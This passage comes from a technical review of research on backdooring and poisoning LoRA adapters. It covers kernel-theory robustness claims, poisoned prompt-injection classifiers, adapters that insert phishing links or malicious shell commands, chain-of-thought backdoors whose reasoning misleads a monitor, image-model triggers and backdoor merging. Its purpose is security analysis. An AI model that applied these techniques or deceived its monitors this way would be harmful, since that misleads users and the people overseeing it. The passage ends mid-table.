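The comparison then becomes fairly short. Because *B* starts at zero, a small change to *A* has no effect on the output at first, and only *B* contributes to the kernel. With *g* and *g′* for the sensitivities of the final output to this layer's output, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives the kernels for one layer:

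full fine-tuning: K = (g·g′)(x·x′)

LoRA: K = (g·g′)(Ax·Ax′)

difference, LoRA minus full: (g·g′) xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x′

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Everything that separates the two methods is in AᵀA − I. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalues, then no input can have a larger kernel value with itself under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions, and a negative one here means that LoRA responds less in that direction.)

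To analyse security, Liang and colleagues combine the kernel with the gradients of the loss to form a Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively a model responds to its data. They summarise the matrix's eigenvalues as "information bits" and as Rényi entropy, and argue that LoRA scores lower on both. Fewer information bits leave less room for a backdoor alongside the ordinary task. Lower entropy makes the model less able to fit clean and corrupted examples together, so untargeted poisoning does more damage.

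### Checking the algebra

The central theorem states that AᵀA − I is negative semi-definite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is positive, when the random starting values of *A* have a variance σ² below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs to the layer. It then lists the eigenvalues as σ²*n*, occurring *r* times, and 0 for the rest. None of those is negative, so the theorem as printed contradicts itself. They are in fact the approximate eigenvalues of AᵀA. Subtracting *I* takes 1 from each:

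σ²n − 1, occurring r times

−1, occurring n − r times

The usual LoRA software initializes the entries of *A* with variance σ² = 1/(3*n*). For a layer with 1,024 inputs and rank 8, that gives eight eigenvalues near −2/3 and 1,016 equal to −1. All are negative, so this part of the conclusion still holds after the correction. Liang and colleagues repeat the error in their conference slides, which suggests a typo rather than a faulty proof.

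A second, more serious problem is that LoRA in practice multiplies *BA* by α/*r*, which Liang and colleagues set to 2 in their experiments. This doubles LoRA's sensitivities and so quadruples its kernel. The eight eigenvalues become 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is positive. LoRA then responds more than full fine-tuning in eight directions and less in the other 1,016, so the theorem's ordering of the two kernels no longer holds.

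The formula for information bits also has a slip. It should be half the sum of the *logarithms* of the positive eigenvalues, but the printed version omits the logarithm. Smaller eigenvalues always give a smaller total in the printed version, but in the corrected one this is guaranteed only if both matrices have the same number of positive eigenvalues. Suppose full fine-tuning has eigenvalues 2 and 0.1, and LoRA has 1.5 and 0. Each of LoRA's is smaller, but the corrected formula, using natural logarithms, gives full fine-tuning ½ log(2 × 0.1) = −0.80 and LoRA ½ log 1.5 = 0.20, so the ranking reverses. A low-rank restriction could cause this by turning a small eigenvalue into zero.

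The entropy claim also depends on the chosen order of the Rényi entropy, *q*. The formula divides by 1 − *q*, so the sign reverses when *q* is above 1, and smaller eigenvalues then give LoRA the higher entropy.

With these corrections, the ranking of the two methods holds if the multiplier is 1, the two matrices have the same number of positive eigenvalues, and *q* is below 1. This result is much narrower than the original, but the errors don't show that the opposite ranking is true.

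### Scale and the frozen detector

Even the narrower result is partly an effect of the kernel's scale. Averaged over random starting values, AᵀA equals *rσ²* times the identity. For rank 8 and 1,024 inputs, this is 8/3,072, so LoRA's kernel averages 1/384 of the full fine-tuning kernel, or 1/96 with a multiplier of 2. In plain gradient descent, a kernel 384 times smaller has the same effect as a learning rate 384 times smaller, so raising the rate undoes it. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely ignores the size of the gradients early in training. Slower learning makes a model more robust to poison in the sense of *M*, but also delays learning the task.

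*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* shows how much the starting variance matters. When it is 1/*r*, the average of AᵀA is exactly the identity, and at a high enough rank the LoRA and full fine-tuning kernels are almost equal. The same mathematics then predicts no difference in robustness. However, for a thousand examples, inputs and sensitivities of length at most 1, and a tolerance of 0.5, the paper's formula guarantees this near-equality only at a rank of about 550 or more, so it can't show that the methods are equivalent at rank 8.

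Changing the scale doesn't affect which input directions *A* maps to zero. If *A* has rank 8 and 1,024 inputs, it maps 1,016 independent directions to zero. In the infinite-width theory, *A* stays at its random initial value, so training can't change which directions these are.

In the payment example, suppose the random start had been *a* = (1, 1, 1). The clean input (2, 2, 1) and the triggered input (4, 0, 1) would both give *a·x* = 5, so no choice of *b* could make the update differ between them. If training can move *a* to (1, −1, 0), the backdoor is easy to learn. The theory assumes that *A* stays fixed, although LoRA trains both *A* and *B*. It also doesn't apply to an adapter publisher who sets the weights directly, because that attacker doesn't depend on training dynamics.

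The rank-one example shows that a backdoor doesn't always need a high-rank update. Liang's plain-language account, *LoRA Security*, therefore can't be right in general when it explains the result by calling backdoors "inherently high-rank signals" that a low-rank update weakens. A backdoor may need a higher rank if, for example, its trigger is a writing style that no single direction captures, but a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase doesn't necessarily need one.

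### Does the kernel theory apply to poisoned data?

Real layers are finite, so applying the infinite-width theory requires some evidence that actual fine-tuning behaves similarly. Liang and colleagues take this evidence from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, which tests RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Each task is phrased as filling in a blank. For example, the model might complete a film review ending in "It was" with "great" or "terrible". Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, meaning that the sensitivities stayed roughly fixed and a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from training.

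That is decent support for some short training runs on clean data. But its theoretical explanation requires the pretrained model to be nearly able to do the task already, so that training has little left to change. More precisely, the error signal on every training example before fine-tuning must shrink to zero as the model gets wider.

Poisoned examples seem to violate that condition by design. Given a glowing review that contains a trigger phrase, a capable model will predict "great", but the attacker has labelled the review "terrible". A wider model will probably assign "great" an even higher probability, so the error signal stays large. Kernel behaviour might still occur on poisoned data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and the 14 tasks contained no attacks. Liang and colleagues found no clear relation between the starting variance of *A* and the damage from untargeted poisoning,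 and they concede in their slides that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the kernel theory.

*M* measures how far poison moves the parameters, but it includes neither a trigger nor the attack success rate, which is what an attacker cares about. A backdoor could move the parameters very little and still work on every triggered input.

### Random label errors

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) uses a different theory to reach the opposite conclusion about untargeted poisoning. It starts by counting what a low-rank update can memorise. A *d* × *k* matrix of rank *r* has *r*(*d* + *k* − *r*) independent numbers. Once the training examples outnumber these, there are ways to label them that no rank-*r* update to that matrix can fit. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank 8, the limit is 8 × 2,040 = 16,320 examples. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix adjusts over a million independent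 numbers. Steele argues that an update that can't memorise thousands of random errors has to learn the pattern in the correct labels instead.

Liang and colleagues start from the same shortage of capacity and expect the corrupted examples to crowd out the correct ones. Steele's formula for the expected error helps to show how both effects could occur:

error ≈ r^(−2s) + rd/n + ηrd/n

In this formula, *n* is the number of training examples, η is the share with wrong labels, and *s* describes how easily a low-rank update can capture the true pattern. The formula omits a constant from each term. The first term is the error from too little capacity, and it falls as the rank rises. The other two are the errors from fitting chance patterns and wrong labels, and they grow with the rank. Raising the rank therefore reduces the total error at first, as Liang and colleagues expect, but increases it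 past some best rank. That best rank is lower when more of the labels are wrong.

Steele tested this on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, using DistilBERT, a small language model. With 30% of the labels wrong, a rank of about 8 worked best out of six ranks from 2 to 64. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the training labels at the higher noise levels, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40% of the labels wrong. These experiments support a link between rank and memorising noise. They did not include full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether LoRA tolerates noise better, a claim for which Steele cites earlier work.

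The memorisation limit does not carry over to backdoors, because backdoor examples all follow one rule, that the trigger means the attacker's answer. The payment example stores such a rule in five numbers, whereas random label errors share no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately. Steele also argues that training learns shared patterns early and isolated errors late, because the gradients from consistent examples add up while those from random errors mostly cancel. By that reasoning, training should learn a backdoor as it does other shared patterns, and stopping early to avoid noise would not reliably keep it out.

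### Liang and colleagues' experiments

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions on BERT-large, a 2018 language model whose layers are 1,024 numbers wide. They used six GLUE tasks, set LoRA to rank 8 by default, and ran each experiment five times. LoRA and full fine-tuning received the same proportion of poisoned examples. LoRA was more robust to backdoors, by up to 30% on some tasks, while full fine-tuning was more robust to untargeted poisoning. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, and differences as large as 30% are hard to explain by chance.

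These results may still have a cause other than rank. Low-rank LoRA was trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ used for full fine-tuning. LoRA often needs a higher rate to learn the task, so using the same rate for both would not have been fair either. But learning rate affects how quickly a model learns a rule from a few examples, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of rank. A better comparison would try several rates for each method and compare models with equal clean accuracy.

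The appendix extends the backdoor test to generative models, which write text instead of choosing a label, and these matter more for hosted services. The evidence there is thin. The reported percentages fit a test set of 99 prompts, on which LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by six, four and two prompts. If two equally robust models each gave the attacker's output on about half of the prompts, random variation alone would typically separate them by about seven. (The expected gap is smaller if the success rates are close to 0 or 100%.)

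The theory also predicts that a higher rank makes backdoors easier to plant and untargeted poisoning with random label errors less harmful. As the rank rises, *A* misses fewer directions and LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning. Liang's *LoRA Security* concludes from its experiments that a higher rank improves robustness, without distinguishing between the two attacks. This fits the prediction for untargeted poisoning but conflicts with the one for backdoors. The learning rate also confounds this comparison, because the high-rank adapters used the lower one.

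Other experiments are consistent with the theory that backdoors are easier to plant at higher rank. With 25 poisoned examples, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports an attack success rate of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. *Poison with Style* (2026), which trains a code-writing model to produce insecure code when a trigger is present, finds that the attack gets stronger as the rank rises from 4 to 32. Hosts accept ranks in this range, so a provider could make poisoning harder by lowering its rank limit, though this would somewhat disadvantage customers with large datasets. A lower limit would not stop an attacker who can add more poisoned examples or write the adapter directly.

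A low rank can also make a backdoor harder to remove. In federated learning, where many participants train a model together, *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) finds that a well-planted backdoor lasts longer after the attack ends when the LoRA rank is lower. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines adapters trained on an already poisoned base model and attributes the backdoor's survival to updates that are too weak and point in the wrong directions, rather than to low rank alone.

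## Experiments in which the attacker trains the adapter

An attacker who publishes an adapter controls its data, training and weights, but researchers simulating this attacker rarely use all of that control. The most detailed experiment changes only the dataset. Others rewrite the poisoned text, train in stages or change the loss function, and comparing them gives some idea of how much each extra kind of control helps the attacker.

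### Twenty-five examples among 546

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions, such as a line in an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox. Some developers put a small classifier in front of their main model to catch such text. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained such a classifier as a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data were 546 public prompts labeled "injection" or "benign". To poison them, Lelle copied some of the injections, put a trigger phrase in front of each copy, labeled the copies "benign" and added them to the clean examples. An attacker who knows the phrase can then get injections past the classifier.

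The test set has 116 prompts, of which 60 are injections. With 10 poisoned training examples, the trigger got one of the 60 injections past the adapter (1.7%), no better than it did against an adapter with clean training data. With 25, it got all 60 past. That adapter still classified 111 of the 116 prompts correctly without the trigger (95.7%), as many as the clean one, so the standard test would not reveal the backdoor to a customer.

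Twenty-five poisoned examples in a set of 571 is 4.4%, but Lelle gives the share as 4.2%. That figure fits 23 poisoned examples divided by the 546 clean ones, so the counts are safer to quote than the percentage.

The success rate rises gradually between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. Lelle trained three adapters at every count from 15 to 24. The average success rate was 31% at 15 examples, 56% at 19, 73% at 20 and 94% at 24, with a dip to 69% at 22. Results also varied widely among adapters trained with the same number of poisoned examples, with a standard deviation of up to 22 percentage points. Lelle concludes that some injections are more effective than others. That may be right, but the random seed that picked the poisoned examples also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data, and any of these could be the cause.

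A publisher hardly needs to know which it is, because they can train several adapters, test each one with the trigger and release the best. Someone who only contributes data to another person's training run gets one attempt and may never find out whether it worked, so for them an average of 56% means close to even odds of success.

### Larger models, another family and lower rank

Lelle repeated the attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using the same data, trigger and rank. The number of training runs behind each figure is in brackets.

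| Poisoned examples | Success on Qwen 1.5B | Success on Qwen 7B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.7% (1) | 0% (4) |
| 5 | 0% (1) | 25.6% (3) |
| 10 | 1.7% (1) | 85.0% (3) |
| 15 | 31.1% (3) | 96.1% (3) |
| 20 | 72.8% (3) | 100% (1) |
| 25 | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |

The larger model needs fewer examples. The paper's summary gives that model's success rate with five examples as 58%, but that is the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%.

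Lelle attributes the difference to the capacity of the base model, but the size of the adapter could also explain it. A rank-16 adapter grows with the matrices it attaches to, so it has about 18 million parameters on the 1.5B model and about 40 million on the 7B model. Giving the 7B model an adapter of about rank 7, which would match the size of the one on the 1.5B model, would separate the two explanations.

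On the small model, the success rate fell from 100% at ranks 16 and 32 to 52.8% at rank 8, which gives a partial answer. The rank-8 and rank-32 figures each come from three runs, and the rank-16 figure comes from one. Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% throughout, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the classifier's ordinary performance. The multiplier α/*r* doesn't explain the drop, because Lelle seems to have kept α at 16, which gives the rank-8 adapter the largest multiplier of the three.

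On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, 25 examples produced success rates of roughly 30%, 97% and 90% in three runs. A second evaluation of the third adapter gave 72% rather than 90%, a difference of 11 injections out of 60, although Lelle describes the discrepancies as one to three examples. The attack evidently works on a second model family, but its reliability there is uncertain.

### What the model learns as the trigger

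The trigger in these experiments was a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. It consisted of "per RFC" followed by a number and a section number. Lelle tested the finished adapters with about forty other opening phrases to see what else would set off the backdoor.

On Qwen 1.5B with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time, and 90% of the time without a section number. Citations of other standards bodies in the same format activated it only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" and ignore the rest of the citation. It responded this broadly only once the backdoor was strong. With 20 examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFCs 26%.

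Llama was trained on the same data but learned a different trigger, a lower-case "per" at the start of a phrase. In the two adapters where the attack worked well, phrases that began this way succeeded 96% and 89% of the time, and other phrases succeeded 10% and 6% of the time. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, succeeded 90% and 85% of the time, probably because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per".

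The trigger that an attacker puts in the data may not be the one the model learns, and a publisher has to test the adapter to find out. An accidental trigger as common as "per" increases the share of requests that set off the backdoor, including requests from people who have never heard of it. It also makes discovery more likely, although a test set of 116 prompts could easily contain too few that start with "per" for anyone to notice.

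Lelle also tried a longer trigger on Qwen 1.5B, an ordinary English sentence claiming an administrator's authorisation. Three adapters trained with 25 examples each had success rates of 82%, 90% and 67%. In the first adapter, changing the verb or the last word barely reduced the success rate, while putting the sentence in capitals halved it. In all three, each type of unrelated phrase worked at most 3% of the time. Lelle suggests that the model learns to respond to a rare word if the trigger has one and otherwise has to learn the whole phrase. This is a guess, because only two triggers were tested. The result does show that 25 examples is not a general threshold, since a different phrase on the same model changed the outcome.

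### Where the backdoor acts

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. To find out which parts the backdoor depends on, Lelle compared one clean and one poisoned adapter using activation patching. Lelle ran the clean adapter on thirty triggered injections and recorded the output of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers. The poisoned adapter then processed the same injections with the recorded outputs in place of its own. If the backdoor depends on that matrix in those layers, the attack should fail.

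| Matrix replaced | Most effective layers, out of 28 | Injections that still got through |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 22 of 30 |
| Feed-forward output | 18–21 | 1 of 30 |
| Feed-forward gate | 17–20 | 3 of 30 |
| Attention values | 20–23 | 14 of 30 |

The backdoor's effect therefore passes through the feed-forward blocks somewhat past the middle of the network. The backdoor may not be stored there, though, because replacing a matrix's output also discards what earlier layers contributed to it. The part that recognises the trigger could be in one of those earlier layers.

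Lelle concludes that the attention values play no causal part, although replacing them stopped 8 of the 22 successful attacks. The test also left out the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to. Wang and colleagues' single-vector backdoor relied on that kind of look-up, so attention remains a plausible place for the trigger to be recognised. The baseline of 22 successes in 30 is also unexplained, because the same adapter let through all 60 injections in the main test. The inputs or the scoring must have differed between the two experiments.

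### Longer answers and natural wording

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained adapters for models that write whole answers, whereas a classifier's payload is one word. They trained rank-8 adapters on LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and on ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English model with 6 billion. In the English experiments, a phrase asking for a careful answer or more detail made the model include a link to a phishing site. In the medical experiments, which were in Chinese, a request for an effective drug made the model recommend an invented product.

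In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker pastes the trigger and the payload onto existing training examples. On ChatGLM2, 100 such examples in a set of about 10,000 were enough for a success rate above 92.5%. The LLaMA models needed a much larger share of poisoned data, up to about 30% in some settings. The 7B LLaMA was harder to poison than the larger LLaMA models, as in Lelle's comparison. But ChatGLM2 was smaller than any of them and the easiest to poison, so size is evidently not the only factor.

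Pasted text often reads oddly, so Dong and colleagues developed an attack called POLISHED, in which a stronger model, GPT-3.5, rewrites each poisoned example until the trigger and payload fit the conversation. The rewriting cost less than $20 per dataset. It generally raised the attack's success rate on the LLaMA models, but on ChatGLM2 with 1% poisoned data, it lowered the rate from above 90% to below 20%.

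Their explanation is that rewriting makes the payload less uniform. In one version of the medical data, 97% of the rewritten payload sentences were distinct, compared with 44% in the English data. An adapter can memorise one fixed sentence more easily than many paraphrases of it. They also suspect that GPT-3.5 followed the rewriting instructions less well in Chinese.

Natural wording in the training data helps an adapter publisher by producing a more believable answer, in which the link looks like part of the advice. The publisher does not need it to hide the attack from people inspecting the data, because nobody else sees that data. That would matter more to a data contributor, whose examples somebody might read.

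The adapters showed little sign of the backdoor in normal use. Across all the attacks, the payload's keyword appeared in fewer than 1% of answers to untriggered questions. Thirty volunteers compared answers from a POLISHED adapter and a clean one, and on average rated the poisoned adapter's answers slightly higher.

### Commands that a computer will run

Dong and colleagues also connected the 33B LLaMA to a computer's command line through LangChain, a software library that lets language models use tools. These tests used poisoned examples without the polishing. The trigger was a request to download and install a popular code editor, and the payload was a command to fetch and run a script from the attacker's address, with a harmless placeholder as the script. The researchers tested a hundred rewordings of the request to imitate real users. The best adapter produced a working malicious command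 for 64% of them, and merging adapters raised this to 86%. Unrelated requests never produced the attacker's command. In a similar test with email, up to 63% of triggered requests produced a message with the phishing link.

The victim triggers this backdoor with an ordinary request, so it would also work inside a company's private tool, where the attacker can't enter prompts.

Adding more poisoned examples did not always make the attacks more effective. When their number rose from 30% to 50% of the number of clean examples, the share of working commands fell from 64% to 30%, and the email attack stopped working. At the lowest proportion of poisoned examples, 77% of answers contained the attacker's download command, but only 52% would run.

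That gap should widen as the payload gets longer, if every token has to be right. Suppose a model reproduces each token of a memorised text correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would then reproduce a 20-token command without error 98% of the time (0.999²⁰), but a 700-token page only about half the time (0.999⁷⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show why a success rate for a one-word label is weak evidence of whether an adapter can reproduce a long document or a program. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 700 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 take about 12,000 bits, and the adapter holds millions of numbers.

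### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people sometimes read this *chain of thought* to check whether the answer is trustworthy. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters that control both the reasoning and the answer, using three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

The training has two stages. In the first, the adapter learns from 500 harmful requests that contain the trigger, mixed with ordinary examples. Each harmful request is paired with reasoning that describes the danger, followed by an answer that complies anyway. This teaches the model to comply when the trigger is present, whatever its reasoning contains. The second stage uses 80 examples in which the reasoning also supports the harmful answer.

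On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, models with the adapters complied 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% to 3% of the time when it was absent. On StrongREJECT, a similar set, they complied 90% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Chang and colleagues also report that the reasoning followed the attacker's pattern in nearly every triggered case. They measured this by searching for marker words from the training template, which shows that the model reproduced the template but gives little evidence of how it reached its answer.

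The adapters from the first stage are arguably more worrying. With the trigger, they complied with every AdvBench request after writing reasoning that still treated the request as unsafe, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would wrongly predict a refusal. However, these were ordinary chat models that had learned the behaviour from examples. The result may not carry over to models trained extensively to reason, whose answers may depend more on their written reasoning.

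Without the trigger, the finished adapters looked safe. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones, they fully refused 87% to 97% of the unsafe prompts. They also refused about 15% of the safe ones, which an attentive customer might notice. With one attempt per problem, their mathematics scores changed little, except on DeepSeek-7B, where the score rose from 39% to 51%. The paper also reports larger gains, but these come from comparing five attempts per problem after the attack with what appears to be a single attempt before it.

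Chang and colleagues argue that training in two stages keeps the backdoor inactive when the trigger is absent. When they trained LoRA adapters on the second-stage data alone, the models complied with 99% of triggered AdvBench requests but also with 14% to 54% of untriggered ones. That dataset seems to consist only of triggered examples, so the adapter could not have learned from it to respond differently without the trigger. Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary examples do much to keep the backdoor inactive. When the training data contained 5,000 ordinary examples and 80 poisoned ones, two of the three models still complied with 12% and 15% of untriggered AdvBench requests. With 6,000 ordinary examples, none of the three complied with any.

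### When poisoned data alone fails

Changing the dataset was enough in Lelle's experiment, but Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, also had to change the training objective. They worked with Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text, and wanted an adapter that draws a car when the user asks for "a car" and a cat when the user asks for "a cool car". They poisoned about 30% of the training data. Ordinary LoRA training on this data produced the wrong image only 5.4% of the time. With the changed objective, in an attack they call MasqLoRA, the rate was 99.8%.

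The attack is difficult because the two requests are so similar. The model's text encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists for "cool car" and "car" are close. Ordinary examples train the model to draw cars from such numbers, while poisoned examples train it to draw cats. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the loss that moves the trigger's encoding towards "cat" and away from "car", so the image generator receives an encoding it can already turn into a picture of a cat. They also gave the poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps of image generation, which determine the overall layout.

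Size is probably not the reason the successful adapter worked, although it was larger than the failed one (28 million parameters against 15 million). On the bigger SDXL model, the two adapters were much closer in size (210 and 180 million), and the success rates were just as far apart, at 99.6% and 4.9%. The attack also largely failed when the researchers removed the new loss term and kept the rest.

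Lyu and colleagues compare low-rank training to a filter that lets through smooth changes and blocks sharp ones. But their own attack uses a low-rank adapter, with ranks of 8 and 16 in its two parts, so a low-rank update can evidently encode a sharp change. Ordinary training failed to find such an update. A publisher who trains on their own computer can get around this by adding a loss term that acts on the model's internal encodings, which Tinker's custom losses couldn't express.

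The extra control has drawbacks. When the new term was too strong, plain requests for a car also began to produce cats. A version that hid violent or sexual content behind an artistic style was less reliable, with success rates between 75% and 88%.

### Soft prompts

Attacks through soft prompts are older than most of this work. Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) showed in *PoisonPrompt* that both soft prompts and prompts made of real words can carry a backdoor, in tests across three prompting methods, six datasets and three language models.

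It may seem odd that a few fixed vectors can behave differently when a trigger appears. The condition comes from attention. At each layer, a token's attention output is a weighted average over everything before it, which splits into two parts:

output = (1 − λ) × average over the user's text + λ × average over the soft prompt

Here λ is the share of the token's attention that goes to the soft prompt, and it depends on the token. If the user's text has a total attention weight of 10 and the soft prompt has 0.1, λ is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, and the soft prompt has almost no effect. If a trigger makes the token match the soft prompt's vectors so well that their weight rises to 30, λ becomes 30/40, or 75%, and the soft prompt has most of the influence.

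Within that layer, a soft prompt shrinks the attention weights of all the user's words by the same factor, so it can't change how the model divides attention among them. A LoRA adapter can change this division because it may alter the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The restriction on soft prompts weakens in later layers, whose inputs the prompt has already influenced. But a soft prompt still depends on the frozen model to recognise the trigger and produce the payload, whereas LoRA can build a new detector or store new text in the weights.

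A soft prompt is also smaller than a low-rank adapter. A hundred-vector prompt for Qwen 2.5 1.5B would have 153,600 numbers, about 1/120 as many as Lelle's rank-16 adapter. That is plenty for a short rule, such as giving a fixed label after a certain phrase. A soft prompt seems much less likely to be able to store a long text that the base model has never seen, or to learn a distinction as fine as the one between "car" and "cool car".

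### From a local test to a hosted service

None of the four LoRA studies ran its attack on a hosted service. In principle this shouldn't matter much, because a host that serves the same base model adds the same *BAx* to each layer. But the text around the trigger may differ. Lelle always put the trigger at the start of the user's message, and Llama apparently learned to detect it there. An application that inserts its own text before the user's might stop that backdoor from working. Dong and colleagues found that a trigger and payload at the beginning worked better than the same attack at the end.

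The base models are also small by current standards. The largest language model tested is a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023, far smaller than the largest bases on Tinker. Lelle's results suggest that larger models are easier to poison, but they cover only two sizes of one model family and a task with 546 clean examples. Backdooring an adapter trained on tens of thousands of varied conversations might require more poison or a different kind.

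A host may also check a model's output. A filter for dangerous content could catch many of the answers in Chang and colleagues' experiments, and a tool that requires permission before running a command would give victims of Dong and colleagues' attack a chance to notice the strange address. Neither check would help against Lelle's backdoor, because its entire output is the word "benign".

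## Experiments in which adapters are merged or used together

In the experiments so far, the attacker trained the backdoor and the useful skill into the same adapter. This requires a dataset for each skill, so an attacker who wanted to reach many kinds of victim would have to repeat the work for each skill. But adapters for popular skills are already online, and an attacker can train a backdoor once and combine it with them. Customers also combine adapters themselves, for example to get a model that is good at both mathematics and programming.

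### Merging as a weighted sum

Merging two LoRA adapters made for the same base model means adding their updates:

W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Whoever merges the adapters chooses the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which are ordinary numbers, so no training is needed. If the second adapter holds a backdoor, it contributes little on ordinary requests and a lot on triggered ones. Adding the first adapter may shrink that contribution but doesn't cancel it.

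In the earlier payment example, the original layer scored rejection 9 points above approval for the triggered payment, and the backdoor added 12 points to the score for approval. Suppose there is also a useful adapter that catches a type of fraud. The original layer wrongly scores approval 2 points above rejection for these fraudulent payments, and the useful adapter adds 5 points to the score for rejection. For simplicity, each adapter adds nothing to either score on the other's inputs.

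| Weight of useful adapter | Weight of backdoor | Lead of the right answer on a fraudulent payment | Lead of the attacker's answer on a triggered payment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 9.6 − 9 = 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 | 4 − 9 = −5 |

A negative lead means that the adapter no longer changes the decision. At full weight, both behaviours remain. Averaging the two adapters weakens both behaviours, and in this example the backdoor fails first. In the last row, a third adapter takes the remaining weight and neither behaviour remains. An attacker can choose weights that keep the backdoor working only if the attacker, rather than the victim, does the merging. Real adapters also interfere with each other because each changes the input to later layers, so experiments are needed to measure how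 much of either behaviour is left.

Some software uses a shortcut that adds the *B* matrices together and the *A* matrices together before multiplying. This gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

If the matrices are single numbers, with *B*₁ = 1, *A*₁ = 2, *B*₂ = 3 and *A*₂ = 1, the exact sum *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ is 2 + 3 = 5, while the shortcut (*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) gives 4 × 3 = 12. The extra terms, *B*₁*A*₂ and *B*₂*A*₁, connect one adapter's detector to the other's output, so a request that only concerns the useful task could set off part of the payload. The exact sum avoids this, but the sum of two rank-16 updates to the same matrix can need rank 32.

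### The first version of LoRATK

*LoRATK* began as a paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. They used Llama-2-7B with two adapters, one for mathematics and one for programming. One backdoor made the model bring up Amazon when asked about OpenAI, and the other made it speak negatively about Joe Biden.

They first trained the backdoors into the adapters in the usual way and then deleted one part of the mathematics adapter at a time. With the adapter intact, 92.5% of the replies about OpenAI mentioned Amazon. Deleting any one of the four kinds of attention matrix left the rate between 75% and 95%, while deleting the feed-forward part cut it to 35%. The percentages all fit a test of 40 questions, in which case the number of replies mentioning Amazon would have fallen from 37 to 14.

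The adapter's score on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, was 30.5% after the deletion, about the same as a clean adapter's 30.2%. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor and the skill are naturally separate. The evidence for that is modest, because Llama-2 without any adapter scored 27.7%, which left fewer than three points of improvement to lose. The feed-forward part is also the largest, so deleting it would be expected to do more damage to whatever the adapter had learned than deleting a smaller part. If every matrix in this model has an adapter of the same rank, the feed-forward matrices hold about 58% of the adapter's parameters, and each kind of attention matrix holds about 10%.

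Still, if a backdoor is separable from the rest of an adapter, an attacker should be able to train it on its own and add it to a clean adapter. This worked well for the Amazon backdoor. After merging, Amazon appeared in 90% of the replies and the MathQA score barely changed. It worked less well for the Biden backdoor. Replies about Biden scored 51 on a scale where 100 is fully positive, compared with 76 for the clean adapter and 32 when the researchers trained the backdoor in directly, so merging kept a little over half of the effect.

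A victim who adds a clean adapter doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor either. When the researchers merged the infected mathematics adapter with a clean programming adapter, the Amazon rate was 80%. (The paper's text gives 90%, but that figure is from the previous experiment.) When the programming adapter was the infected one, the rate was 55%.

The same arithmetic applies when someone puts an adapter on a fine-tuned version of its base model, because that version is the base model plus an update. Llama-2-chat, which was trained to be a safe assistant, still mentioned Amazon 60% of the time with the infected mathematics adapter. With the programming adapter, it did so only 15% of the time, and the adapter's programming skill didn't transfer at all.

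### One backdoor, many adapters

The 2025 version tests the idea on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with adapters for commonsense reasoning (eight tests), medical exam questions and programming. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to help, or comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the feed-forward part of a backdoor adapter cut the insult backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while removing any other part had no effect. Liu and colleagues therefore trained backdoor adapters that change only the feed-forward matrices, and merged them with task adapters of five layouts.

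| Base model and task | Score with the clean adapter | Score after merging | Attack success rate |
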